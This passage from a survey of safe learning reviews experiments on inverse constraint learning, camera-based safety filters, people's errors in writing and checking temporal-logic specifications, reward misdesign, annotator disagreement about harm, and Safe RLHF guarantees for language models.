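In every maze, the planner got a better reward with either learned map than with the true map, but it also committed more violations. This suggests that it was taking shortcuts through forbidden areas that the learned maps marked as allowed. The maps may well have been too strict in other places, but only permissive errors help a planner find shorter routes. The other accuracy measure, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. It can't distinguish permissive errors from strict ones because both lower the score.

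On five simulated walking and hopping robots, CF-KKT averaged 2.8 to 74.3 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 82.3 to 170.1 for ICSDICE. The phrase "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. The researchers then trained the robots' policies on 200,000 further steps of imperfect behaviour, with the learned constraint as a filter.

CF-KKT gets its evidence about unsafe behaviour by starting from a demonstrated state, varying the expert's actions for 24 steps and keeping the variations that would earn more reward. On each robot, at least 92% of the kept variations violated the hidden constraint. However, all this evidence lies within 24 imagined steps of a demonstration, so the neural network has to extrapolate beyond that range. The predictions also become less reliable as the variations move away from the data.

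The method also depends heavily on the reward its designers assume. When the researchers replaced the exact reward with one estimated by a neural network, the ant's violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced this to 67.0, still more than four times the original figure. The same correction fully restored the half-cheetah's results, but it requires knowing the true slope.

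### Demonstrations by people

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) asked people to steer simulated robots from a keyboard. They recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained every algorithm three times. The simulator added to a hidden cost whenever a robot broke a safety rule, for example by leaving a permitted area.

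The SafeQIL method uses a classifier to estimate how closely each state resembles the demonstrations, and penalises unfamiliar states. It does not produce an explicit constraint. The robot can earn reward again once it returns to familiar states. The table shows the average cost per run, with the reward in brackets.

| Task | People | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) |
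| Drive in a circle | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) |
| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

The people incurred no safety cost in any task, and no algorithm matched them. On the first task, VICRL caused more harm than the agent with no constraint. On the button task, VICRL was so restrictive that the robot failed, but the robot still incurred a safety cost of 34.7. A strict constraint can therefore still be unsafe, because it can forbid moves the robot needs for its task while allowing dangerous ones.

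SafeQIL errs towards caution in states unlike those in the demonstrations. It reduced cost by 30% to 93% relative to the unconstrained agent across the four tasks, but its performance suffered greatly. In the goal task, it earned less than half the reward that people earned without violations. Its cost also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 73 across the three button-task runs, which was larger than the average cost.

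### Asking for better demonstrations

Extra demonstrations add little if they all follow similar routes, so the method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses which ones to request. It looks for a point on the estimated boundary where its statistical model's estimate is least certain, and requests a demonstration that starts on one side of that point and ends on the other. An expert who wants a short route will then probably touch the real boundary there.

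In one simulated test, the active method misclassified 11 of 2,500 random points around an obstacle of unknown shape, while a baseline with randomly sampled requests misclassified 127. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the active method misclassified about 219 of 27,000 points and the baseline about 1,558. The method also learned the shape of a physical obstacle from demonstrations by a real robot arm with seven joints, but the researchers gave no accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

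The paper distinguishes false-unsafe errors, which forbid a harmless state, from false-safe errors, which permit a harmful one. It marks both on maps of the obstacles but does not count them separately, so readers cannot tell from an accuracy of 99.6% how many of the remaining errors are false-safe. The baseline's extra mistakes are mostly near the edges of obstacles, where a robot looking for the shortest route will spend much of its time.

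Requesting informative demonstrations can also be risky. The method places the start and end points close to the suspected hazard. By default, it accepts most of these points if it estimates at least a 55% chance that they are safe, but for one type of starting point the threshold is only 30%. This is harmless when a computer generates the demonstrations, but in a hospital a nurse might be asked to start the robot beside the wet floor.

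### Learned labels and true labels on the same task

Few of these experiments compare a learned constraint with a correct one while keeping everything else the same. The clearest comparison is by Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They trained a neural network as a barrier function, using a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. They trained another network on states with the true labels. Because both networks fed the same kind of safety filter, the difference between them shows roughly how much is lost by learning the constraint instead of knowing it.

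| Simulated system | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wheeled robot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai describe the two as comparable, which is fair for the first three systems but not for the quadrotor. Part of the gap comes from a shortcut that saved computing time during training. Without it, the collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels. The harm in this task was hitting the ground, and although an engineer could simply write "height must stay above zero", learning the rule from 60 demonstrations made the aircraft much less safe.

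The learned constraint erred in different directions on different tasks. The wheeled robot's demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, so the constraint also marked the empty space farther away as unsafe. This helps explain why the robot never collided but reached its goal less often. In the quadrotor task, which had six quantities to track instead of two, the errors led to crashes.

A baseline called ROCBF uses a simpler cautious rule that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. With this rule, the wheeled robot had no collisions but succeeded only 9.8% of the time. The quadrotor crashed in 75% of runs and never succeeded. Marking unfamiliar states as unsafe helps only if the system can stay out of them, and an aircraft that is already tilted and falling may not be able to.

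### Safety filters that work from camera images

The methods described so far all use measurements such as position and speed. A robot in a home or hospital often has only camera images, and some harms, such as spilling a drink, are hard to express in coordinates. Researchers have therefore built safety filters inside learned world models. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts how an action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images learns a safety margin, ℓ(z), which is positive when the latent state z is safe and negative when it represents a failure.

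Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe how such a filter works out which states lead to failure. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a: V(z′)}

where z′ is the state the model predicts after action a. The value is the smallest margin on the best available path, so a negative value means that the robot is bound to fail whatever it does. Like a shield, the filter replaces an action when the predicted next state's value is too low.

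The calculation relies entirely on the model's predictions, so it is only as accurate as they are. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training images never showed it inside the rectangle. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the next frame. The filter would therefore have allowed the action. Seo and colleagues explain that such errors can even make a filter miss failures that were in the training data, if the model wrongly predicts a way to escape them.

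The formula makes this problem worse because it takes the maximum over all actions. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for just one action in a hundred, the formula will pick that action.

Their remedy is to treat uncertainty itself as a kind of failure. They train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how far they disagree, a quantity u. The networks tend to agree on familiar situations, including noisy ones, and to disagree where data are missing. The new safety margin is

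min{ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ a positive scaling factor. Suppose a robot arm is about to pull a block from a Jenga tower, and the model imagines that the tower will stand, with a margin of 0.8. If κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and the networks disagree by 0.9, the new margin is −0.4 and the filter stops the arm.

The researchers set ε using recordings held back from training. They choose a value high enough that a familiar movement will not trigger the alarm, with a chosen probability such as 95%. They tested the filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real arm, including Jenga with a person steering. They report that it prevented failures even though the training data covered few of the ways things could go wrong.

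The guarantee on ε limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Limiting those would require examples of unfamiliar hazards, which by definition nobody has. The guarantee also assumes that the held-back recordings are typical of the training data. More importantly, disagreement between the networks shows only that a situation is new. If the training images include hundreds of robots parked in the doorway of a resuscitation room and nobody labelled them as failures, the networks' predictions will agree with high confidence and the filter will let the robot park there. Uncertainty estimates can restore some protection against distribution shift, but not against a harm that was left out of the labels and looks ordinary in the data.

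*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder also limits a safety filter, which can distinguish two situations only if the encoder represents them differently. If the encoder discards the sheen on a wet floor, wet and dry floors have the same latent state, and the filter has to block both or allow both. The paper measures how much extra caution this causes in three designs. The first adds a safety classifier to a finished world model, so the safety labels can't change what the encoder keeps. The second includes the labels when training the world model, and the third adds a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

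Even a good model can become inaccurate during use. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. From recent errors it builds a set of states the robot might be in and uses the lowest safety value in that set. This makes the filter more cautious after poor predictions and can make it less so when they improve. But the method detects an error only after it occurs, which may be too late if the first error topples the tower.

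Image-based filters may have an advantage when people discover a new harm. Most designs fix the failure set, so a new harm requires new labels and more training. But *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter that takes the forbidden situation as an input, which lets a user supply an image of what to avoid while the robot is running. A nurse could in principle show it a photograph of a blocked doorway. This would take about as little effort as adding a clause to a written specification, as long as a picture can capture the harm. A picture might not capture an interrupted conversation between a doctor and a patient's family, because it would probably look much like any other conversation in a corridor.

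### When the rule is correct but an assumption fails

The maze experiments also show that a correct rule can fail when the robot doesn't follow its planned path exactly. With the true map, the planner never chose a forbidden cell, but the robot spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden regions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the controller cut the corners of rectangular obstacles while following the path. Similarly, the quadrotor trained on true labels still crashed in 1.5% of runs, since a neural network that approximates a barrier function has no proof of safety.

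None of these experiments tests a formally verified shield with its assumptions deliberately broken, but the hospital robot's barrier function allows a rough calculation of what would happen. When the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, the function leaves it just enough room to stop half a metre from a person approaching at the same speed. If the person walks at 1.8 metres per second, the gap shrinks to 5 centimetres, which breaks the rule but hurts nobody. A porter running at 3 metres per second would reach the robot after about a second, while it was still moving at 0.54 metres per second.

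In this case the harm grows gradually with the size of the error, because the shield has a physical margin and keeps braking after its assumption fails. The margin does not protect against a harm that the specification omits, such as the blocked doorway.

### Harms outside the experiment

The researchers had to know the true constraint to count violations, which limits what these results can show about harms that constraint omits. For example, if a simulated quadrotor learned to stay off the ground by hovering next to a window, its collision rate would be low even if hovering there caused a harm the researchers hadn't specified.

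The experimenters also chose constraints that would affect the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues adjusted their thresholds so that an agent could earn more reward by breaking the constraint. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it favours methods that learn from the reward experts gave up. The tests seldom include harms that lie off the high-reward routes, such as the hospital's wet showers.

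Some of the tuning also relied on the hidden answer. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned all the algorithms to improve the balance between reward and the hidden cost. Yang and Sibai used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 for labelling a state as unsafe, and found that a poor choice could make performance much worse. Engineers cannot tune against a harm that nobody has identified, so the published violation rates are probably lower than they would achieve.

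Simulation can also make the surroundings too simple. In the motorway tests, the other cars follow their recorded paths and do not brake when the test car cuts in, so the tests cannot measure how much a dangerous manoeuvre would disrupt the traffic behind.

The "written" rule in each experiment is the true constraint by definition, so it cannot have the main weakness of real specifications, which is that people leave things out. Most of the demonstrations come from programs that know one rule and have no reason to avoid anything else. A learned cost therefore cannot pick up harms that experts avoided without mentioning them, which is its main potential strength. Even where people gave the demonstrations, the simulator counted only the hazards that its designers had built in.

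A fairer test, which none of the experiments described here used, would need two teams. The first would choose several harms and record people who know how to avoid them. The second would write a specification and train a safety cost without seeing the full list of harms. The first team would then count every kind of harm each robot caused.

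## Experiments with people who write, read and judge

The two teams in such a test would have to write rules, check them, and show or judge what counts as safe. Researchers have studied people doing each of these jobs, usually one at a time and on small tasks.

### Checking a specification

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case had a map and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, no plan could meet it, or some plan could meet it and still lose.

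The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%, but half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading them would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards approving specifications. They usually judged valid ones correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. One such plan is enough to show that a specification can work, but judging whether it is safe requires considering every plan it permits. Reviewers who stop at the first winning plan therefore tend to approve unsafe specifications.

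The notation does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Some cases showed the formula in symbols, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with score (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A hospital therefore could not rely on an expert reviewer's confidence to tell a sound specification from a faulty one.

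Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

In a follow-up with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether reviewers do better if they have to work through examples. An agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. This time participants could answer only valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Two groups had to draw paths on the map before they answered. They needed three paths that obeyed the specification and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each path obeyed the specification. The accuracy and times below exclude participants who gave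 up.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and accuracy averaged 65% overall. But with so few people, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The five-point gap between the top and bottom rows is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, so drawing with feedback might have raised accuracy by as much as 16 points or lowered it by as much as 6.

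The paths show one reason why the exercise may not have helped. Participants who approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than participants who rejected it. An invalid specification can permit many winning paths alongside a losing one, so three winning paths are weak evidence that it is valid. One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help reviewers find such cases by showing them the paths with the lowest robustness, meaning those that only just satisfy the formula.

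The bias towards approval did not clearly reappear in this experiment, since people were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones. But Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of students and researchers. The bias is therefore plausible, but its size probably depends on the task and the choice of answers.

Both experiments also gave participants a complete list of the ways to lose. Staff who review a specification for a hospital robot would know their ward much better than these participants knew the game, which might make them more accurate. But they would also face longer formulas, people who move, and harms that nobody has told them to look for. Because the experiments used only static opponents on a grid, we cannot tell from them which of these differences would matter more.

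### Writing a formula

Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). That project began after two of its researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then tested how well people translate formulas into English, which resembles reviewing a specification, and English into formulas, which resembles writing one.

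*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added more groups, including people at a specialist symposium. The first three rows of the table come from the 2022 study and the rest from the later one. The questions varied between groups, so the comparison is only rough.

| Participants | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
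|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on the logic | 48% | 66% |
| Students on the same course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |
| Students on a course about temporal logic, two years | 16% and 16% | 21% and 25% |
| Symposium attendees and colleagues | 20% | 34% |

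Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Even the specialists got about a third of their formulas wrong, although the sentences they had to translate were about three coloured lights, such as "Red is on exactly once". Many of them answered under time pressure and without their usual tools, so their error rate at work may be lower, though sentences about a hospital ward would be harder to translate.

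In the 2022 study, the most common writing error was leaving out "always". The hospital robot's doorway rule, G (call ⇒ F[0,30] clear), starts with G, which means "always". Without that G, the rule applies only to the moment when the robot starts. If nobody is calling at that moment, a robot that blocks the doorway for the rest of the day satisfies the formula, and a verifier will accept it.

Many participants also misunderstood "until". In linear temporal logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud read it as if y might never happen. Engineers who use this operator to write "stay outside the room until the team leaves" also require the team to leave, which the robot cannot control. An algorithm that searches for a guaranteed plan would find none, which would give the engineers a reason to recheck the formula. This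 mistake makes a rule too strong, so it is more likely to show up before anyone uses the robot than leaving out "always", which makes a rule too weak and means the robot can pass every check and still do harm.

People repeat the same mistakes, so software can look for them. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that offers wrong answers which each correspond to a known misunderstanding. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of their answers were wrong. A missing "always" accounted for 29% of the errors, although users only had to choose from a list or answer yes or no. After a mistake in translation, the tutor shows a sequence of events on which the chosen formula and the correct one give different results. A specification editor could do the same for the doorway rule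 by showing the engineers a run in which the first call comes after an hour and asking whether the robot should have moved.

### Help from language models

Engineers can also let a language model write the formula. Tumova and colleagues report growing interest in using language models to translate plain English into temporal logic, including methods that offer guarantees about the translation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system called LIMP, which translates an instruction into linear temporal logic, links its words to objects in the robot's surroundings and computes a plan that satisfies the formula. The plan is correct only relative to that formula, those links and the modelled actions. The tool reduces the work of writing, but a person still has to inspect the translation and make the judgements that participants in the grid experiments found difficult.

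*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested an AI assistant with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each student did three tasks with the tool and three without it. The tasks were to write the conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs, and the intermediate facts that the verifier needs. With the tool, the students succeeded in 18 of 21 tasks (85.7%), though one more failure would have lowered that rate by almost five percentage points.

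The researchers also gave the students tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so somebody had already decided what the code should do. The designers of a hospital robot would not have such tests. The experiment supports using AI to express a known intention in formal language, but it did not test whether the assistant could identify a requirement that nobody had thought of.

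Generated specifications may also be harder to review. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares two rules for a customer-service tool that looks up a user's details, one written by a language model and one by a person. Both were correct, but the model's version was much longer because it repeated checks that belonged to other tools' rules. If the company later changed one of those checks, an engineer would have to find and update the copies too. This is a single example, but extra length is an obvious risk when specifications take much less effort to write but no less effort to read.

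### Costs that people write by hand

Designers can set the numbers in a cost function by hand, without using logic, as Taylor and colleagues did with the penalties in SafeDQN. To see how well researchers do this, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on automated driving in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions, which also apply to cost functions. Most of the published reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks.

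One check is for rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of a good outcome. At least 13 of the 19 publications included such rewards. One publication's reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Another check is whether the reward function ranks two trips the same way people do when nearly everyone prefers one of them.

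The third compares the risks that the function accepts with those that people accept. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 10. If the car crashes with probability p, driving is better than staying parked whenever

(1 − p) − 10p > 0

so the function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. The penalty of 10 looks severe on the page, but few passengers would accept that risk. To make the car stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in a million, the designers would need a penalty of about a million. This calculation takes one line, which is a real advantage of numbers that people have written down.

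Another check is to look for outcomes that matter but are missing from the function, which works only if the person checking can think of them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks. According to the review, some of the checks are impractical to do by hand, such as deciding whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving.

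Booth, Knox and colleagues report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should go without hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

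For 53% of the experts, the best policy under their reward function differed significantly from what they wanted. Because the sample was only 30 people, the true rate among similar experts could plausibly be from about 35% to 71%, but even 35% is high for such a simple task.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to the way people think about scores. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. For example, suppose an expert gives 1 to an agent that is not hungry, 0.5 to one that is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 to one that is both. The order seems right, but if the water is six steps from the food, the best policy under this reward is never to eat. A typical cycle of eating and drinking might have ten steps of eating (10 points), six thirsty steps to the water (−6) and six steps back (3), for a total of 7 points in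 22 steps, or about 0.32 per step. An agent that stays beside the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty earns at least 0.36 per step.

Safety penalties can fail in the same way. SafeDQN's penalty for entering a severely ill patient's area is large compared with the penalty for an ordinary step, but the step penalties on a long detour can add up to more.

The study also found that 68% of the experts had fitted their reward function too closely to their chosen algorithm or its settings. In separate computer experiments on thousands of reward functions, those that worked well with one algorithm or setting often worked badly with another. A penalty that engineers tuned for one learning algorithm may therefore stop working when they upgrade the algorithm, even if the penalty and the ward stay the same.

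Engineers could check a reward function against people's preferences instead of relying on how one agent behaves. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match those of a person with a stake in the result. According to the paper, the metric can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

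### When annotators disagree about harm

People can often avoid hazards they would struggle to describe. Demonstrators and annotators do not need to know logic, which removes the errors that Greenman and colleagues catalogued. However, annotators can disagree about what is harmful, and a cost model has to combine their answers into one number.

The safety labels in Safe RLHF show how this works. Suppose a share p of annotators label an answer harmful and the rest label it harmless. If the ranking of answers and the influence of other examples are left aside, the cost that minimises the label part of the loss is

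C = log(p / (1 − p))

If nine out of ten annotators say "harmful", the cost is 2.2. If they are evenly split, the cost is 0, which is the boundary between harmful and harmless.

Suppose 100 people watch a video of the hospital robot parked across a ramp. Ten of them use wheelchairs, and nine of those ten call it harmful. Only nine of the other 90 agree. The overall share is 18%, so the cost is −1.5 and the model classifies the scene as harmless. If half the annotators used wheelchairs and each group voted in the same proportions, the cost would be 0. The choice of annotators therefore moves the unwritten line between harmful and harmless.

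Taking a majority vote before training would make matters worse, because every remaining label for the ramp would be "harmless" and training would lower the cost further. Keeping the individual labels preserves some of the disagreement, but the cost could be −1.5 whether a few people were seriously harmed or 18% of every group found the scene mildly annoying. Designers could instead train a separate cost for each group and apply the limit to the highest. The cost for wheelchair users would be 2.2, so the robot could not park there. Somebody would still have to choose the groups, and people who did no labelling would have no influence.

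Annotators' judgments also depend on their instructions. Many will pass the ramp scene if they have to ask "Could anyone be injured?", but most will probably fail it if they have to ask "Could anyone be unable to get past?" Detailed instructions can also make people much more consistent. To classify the wrong formulas in the 2022 study, two of the researchers did eight rounds of separate labelling, comparing notes after each, and revised their written definitions 18 times. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement reached 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

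This is encouraging, but a disputed harm has no correct version to compare it with, as a wrong formula does. High agreement shows that annotators understand the instructions in the same way, but it provides little evidence about whether the instructions cover the right harms.

Percent agreement can also mislead when harm is rare. If two annotators each label 10% of scenes harmful at random, they will agree on 82% of scenes by chance, mostly because both choose "harmless". If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

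### Finding and repairing the mistakes

A learned cost tolerates random mistakes better than a written formula does, because one careless label usually does little damage. If one annotator out of ten mistakenly marks a clearly harmful scene as harmless, the cost is still 2.2. A careless mistake in a formula can remove nearly all protection, as the missing "always" in the doorway rule does.

When all the annotators make the same mistake, however, a written specification makes it easier to find and correct. If the instructions define harm as physical injury, all ten annotators may label a blocked resuscitation room harmless. Because they agree, nothing in the data looks wrong, and the error spreads through thousands of labels into the weights of a neural network. A specification with the same narrow definition has the error in one place, where a new colleague can still notice it years later.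 Someone can also notice the error in the annotators' instructions, but correcting the instructions does not correct the existing labels.

However, rereading is not a reliable safeguard. Suppose three reviewers each judge 65% of specifications correctly, whether the specification is good or bad, and err independently. A majority vote would be right 72% of the time. If any one reviewer could veto a specification, only 4% of bad ones would get through, but 73% of good ones would also be rejected. If the reviewers shared misunderstandings, both procedures would catch fewer bad specifications than these figures suggest. Showing reviewers a concrete run that breaks their expectations therefore helps more than adding reviewers.

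Once somebody finds the error, correcting a formula is usually quicker than relabelling scenes and retraining a model. Relabelling is easier if the developers kept each annotator's original answers rather than only the majority vote, because they can start with the scenes that divided opinion. Either way, they would also have to recheck the scenes on which everyone agreed, because a bad instruction can lead all the annotators to the same wrong answer.

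## Experiments with language models

Harm is harder to define in a conversation than in a physical setting such as a hospital corridor. A novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock may use the same words as a burglar, and any answer that helps one helps the other. Developers can define harm with a learned cost, a natural-language policy that a language model uses to judge answers, or a formal rule that ordinary code checks. Formal rules work only for things that code can recognise, such as a request to open a customer's file.

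### Results of Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the average of a learned cost while training a language model to be helpful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied it to a three-billion-parameter Llama model and used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers to 100 unseen prompts before and after this training. GPT-4 rated the Safe RLHF answer less harmful in 77 cases and more harmful in 6. It also rated that answer more helpful in 76 cases and less helpful in 16, so the model did not become safer simply by refusing more often.

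Safe RLHF has also performed well against later methods. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, found that their method, which needs less computation, did worse than Beaver-v3, the last of the original Safe RLHF models, on the test set that accompanies its training data. In July 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reported that Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Both papers scored answers with cost models from the Safe RLHF project, which may have favoured Safe RLHF, but it also ranked first in the 2026 experiment when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

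### What the guarantees cover

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that a trained model meets its limit on cost. In their 2025 paper, Chittepu and colleagues add a final test. They train the model under a stricter limit than they need, collect its answers to prompts held back from training, and calculate an upper bound on the average cost:

U = m + t × s / √n

Here m is the average cost of the n answers, s is the standard deviation of those costs, and t depends on the chosen confidence level (about 1.28 for 90% with a large sample). If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

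Suppose the limit is 0, the measured average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 answers, U is about −0.04 and the model passes. With 1,000 answers and the same average, U is about 0.02 and the model fails, because there is too little evidence that its true average is below the limit.

In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the algorithm never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. Thirty trials are too few to rule out a true failure rate of almost 10%, which is about the rate the method allows. GPT-4 judged answers from a model trained with the algorithm less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful for 29. It judged them more helpful for 55 prompts and less helpful for 30. These comparisons used one trained model per method, so random variation in training could explain part of the difference.

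The guarantee covers only the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a low cost, that answer helps the language model pass the test. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can weaken when users change how they phrase requests. They trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a limit of 0 has no clear meaning.

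*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025) keeps the weight on cost fixed during training and applies it only when the average cost is above the limit d:

maximise over π: E[R] − λ × max(0, E[C] − d)

According to its theorem, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For rewards between 0 and 10 and an excess of at most 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate λ by trying several values, and their algorithm does not use the maximum reward. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy. The method is therefore "certifiable" only in an idealised version, and the guarantee for that version limits only an average.

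Du and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee. Their method trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate cost model, and their theorem applies to the unknown cost assumed to lie behind the annotators' choices. The bound on violations approaches zero as the dataset grows, provided the data cover the relevant prompts and answers well enough, but it also contains a term that grows with the number of possible prompts and answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens. No dataset could cover a meaningful share of them, so the bound is little use for a real language model unless researchers add assumptions about how similar answers relate.

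The inference-time method of July 2026 leaves the language model unchanged. In its main form, the model writes several complete answers and the software picks the one with the highest value of R − λC. The weight λ comes from a small set of calibration prompts. For example, suppose the model writes these three answers:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
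|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 |
| General explanation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |

The software picks the full instructions if cost has no weight and the refusal if the weight is too high. In the experiment with a Llama model, calibration gave a weight of 0.6. The selected answers had higher learned scores for helpfulness than those of SafeDPO, a method that retrains the model, and similar scores for harmlessness. According to the paper, the weight is exactly the value that keeps average learned cost at the limit when the software scores complete answers, but it is a heuristic when the software steers each token.

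### Rare and severe harms

Because harmless answers offset harmful ones, a model can meet a limit on average cost and still cause severe harm, if the harm is rare enough. If a model gives 999 harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and one catastrophic answer, the average stays below zero unless the catastrophic answer costs at least 999.

A cost model trained on comparisons is unlikely to give a severely harmful answer a cost high enough to outweigh many harmless ones, because comparisons measure how many annotators agree, not how severe the harm is. If a share p of annotators call one answer more harmful than another, the best-fitting difference in cost is log(p/(1 − p)). This difference is 4.6 when 99% agree that an insult is worse than a polite reply, and also 4.6 when 99% agree that instructions for poisoning someone are worse than a polite reply. Comparing the poisoning instructions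 with the insult might add another 4.6, for a total of about 9. Ten harmless answers with a cost of −1 each would still outweigh that.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. If the new model's answers and a reference model's answers are each sorted from lowest to highest cost, the new model should ideally have an equal or lower cost at every rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Because this is hard to train for directly, the method adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a threshold, which is 10 in the experiments.

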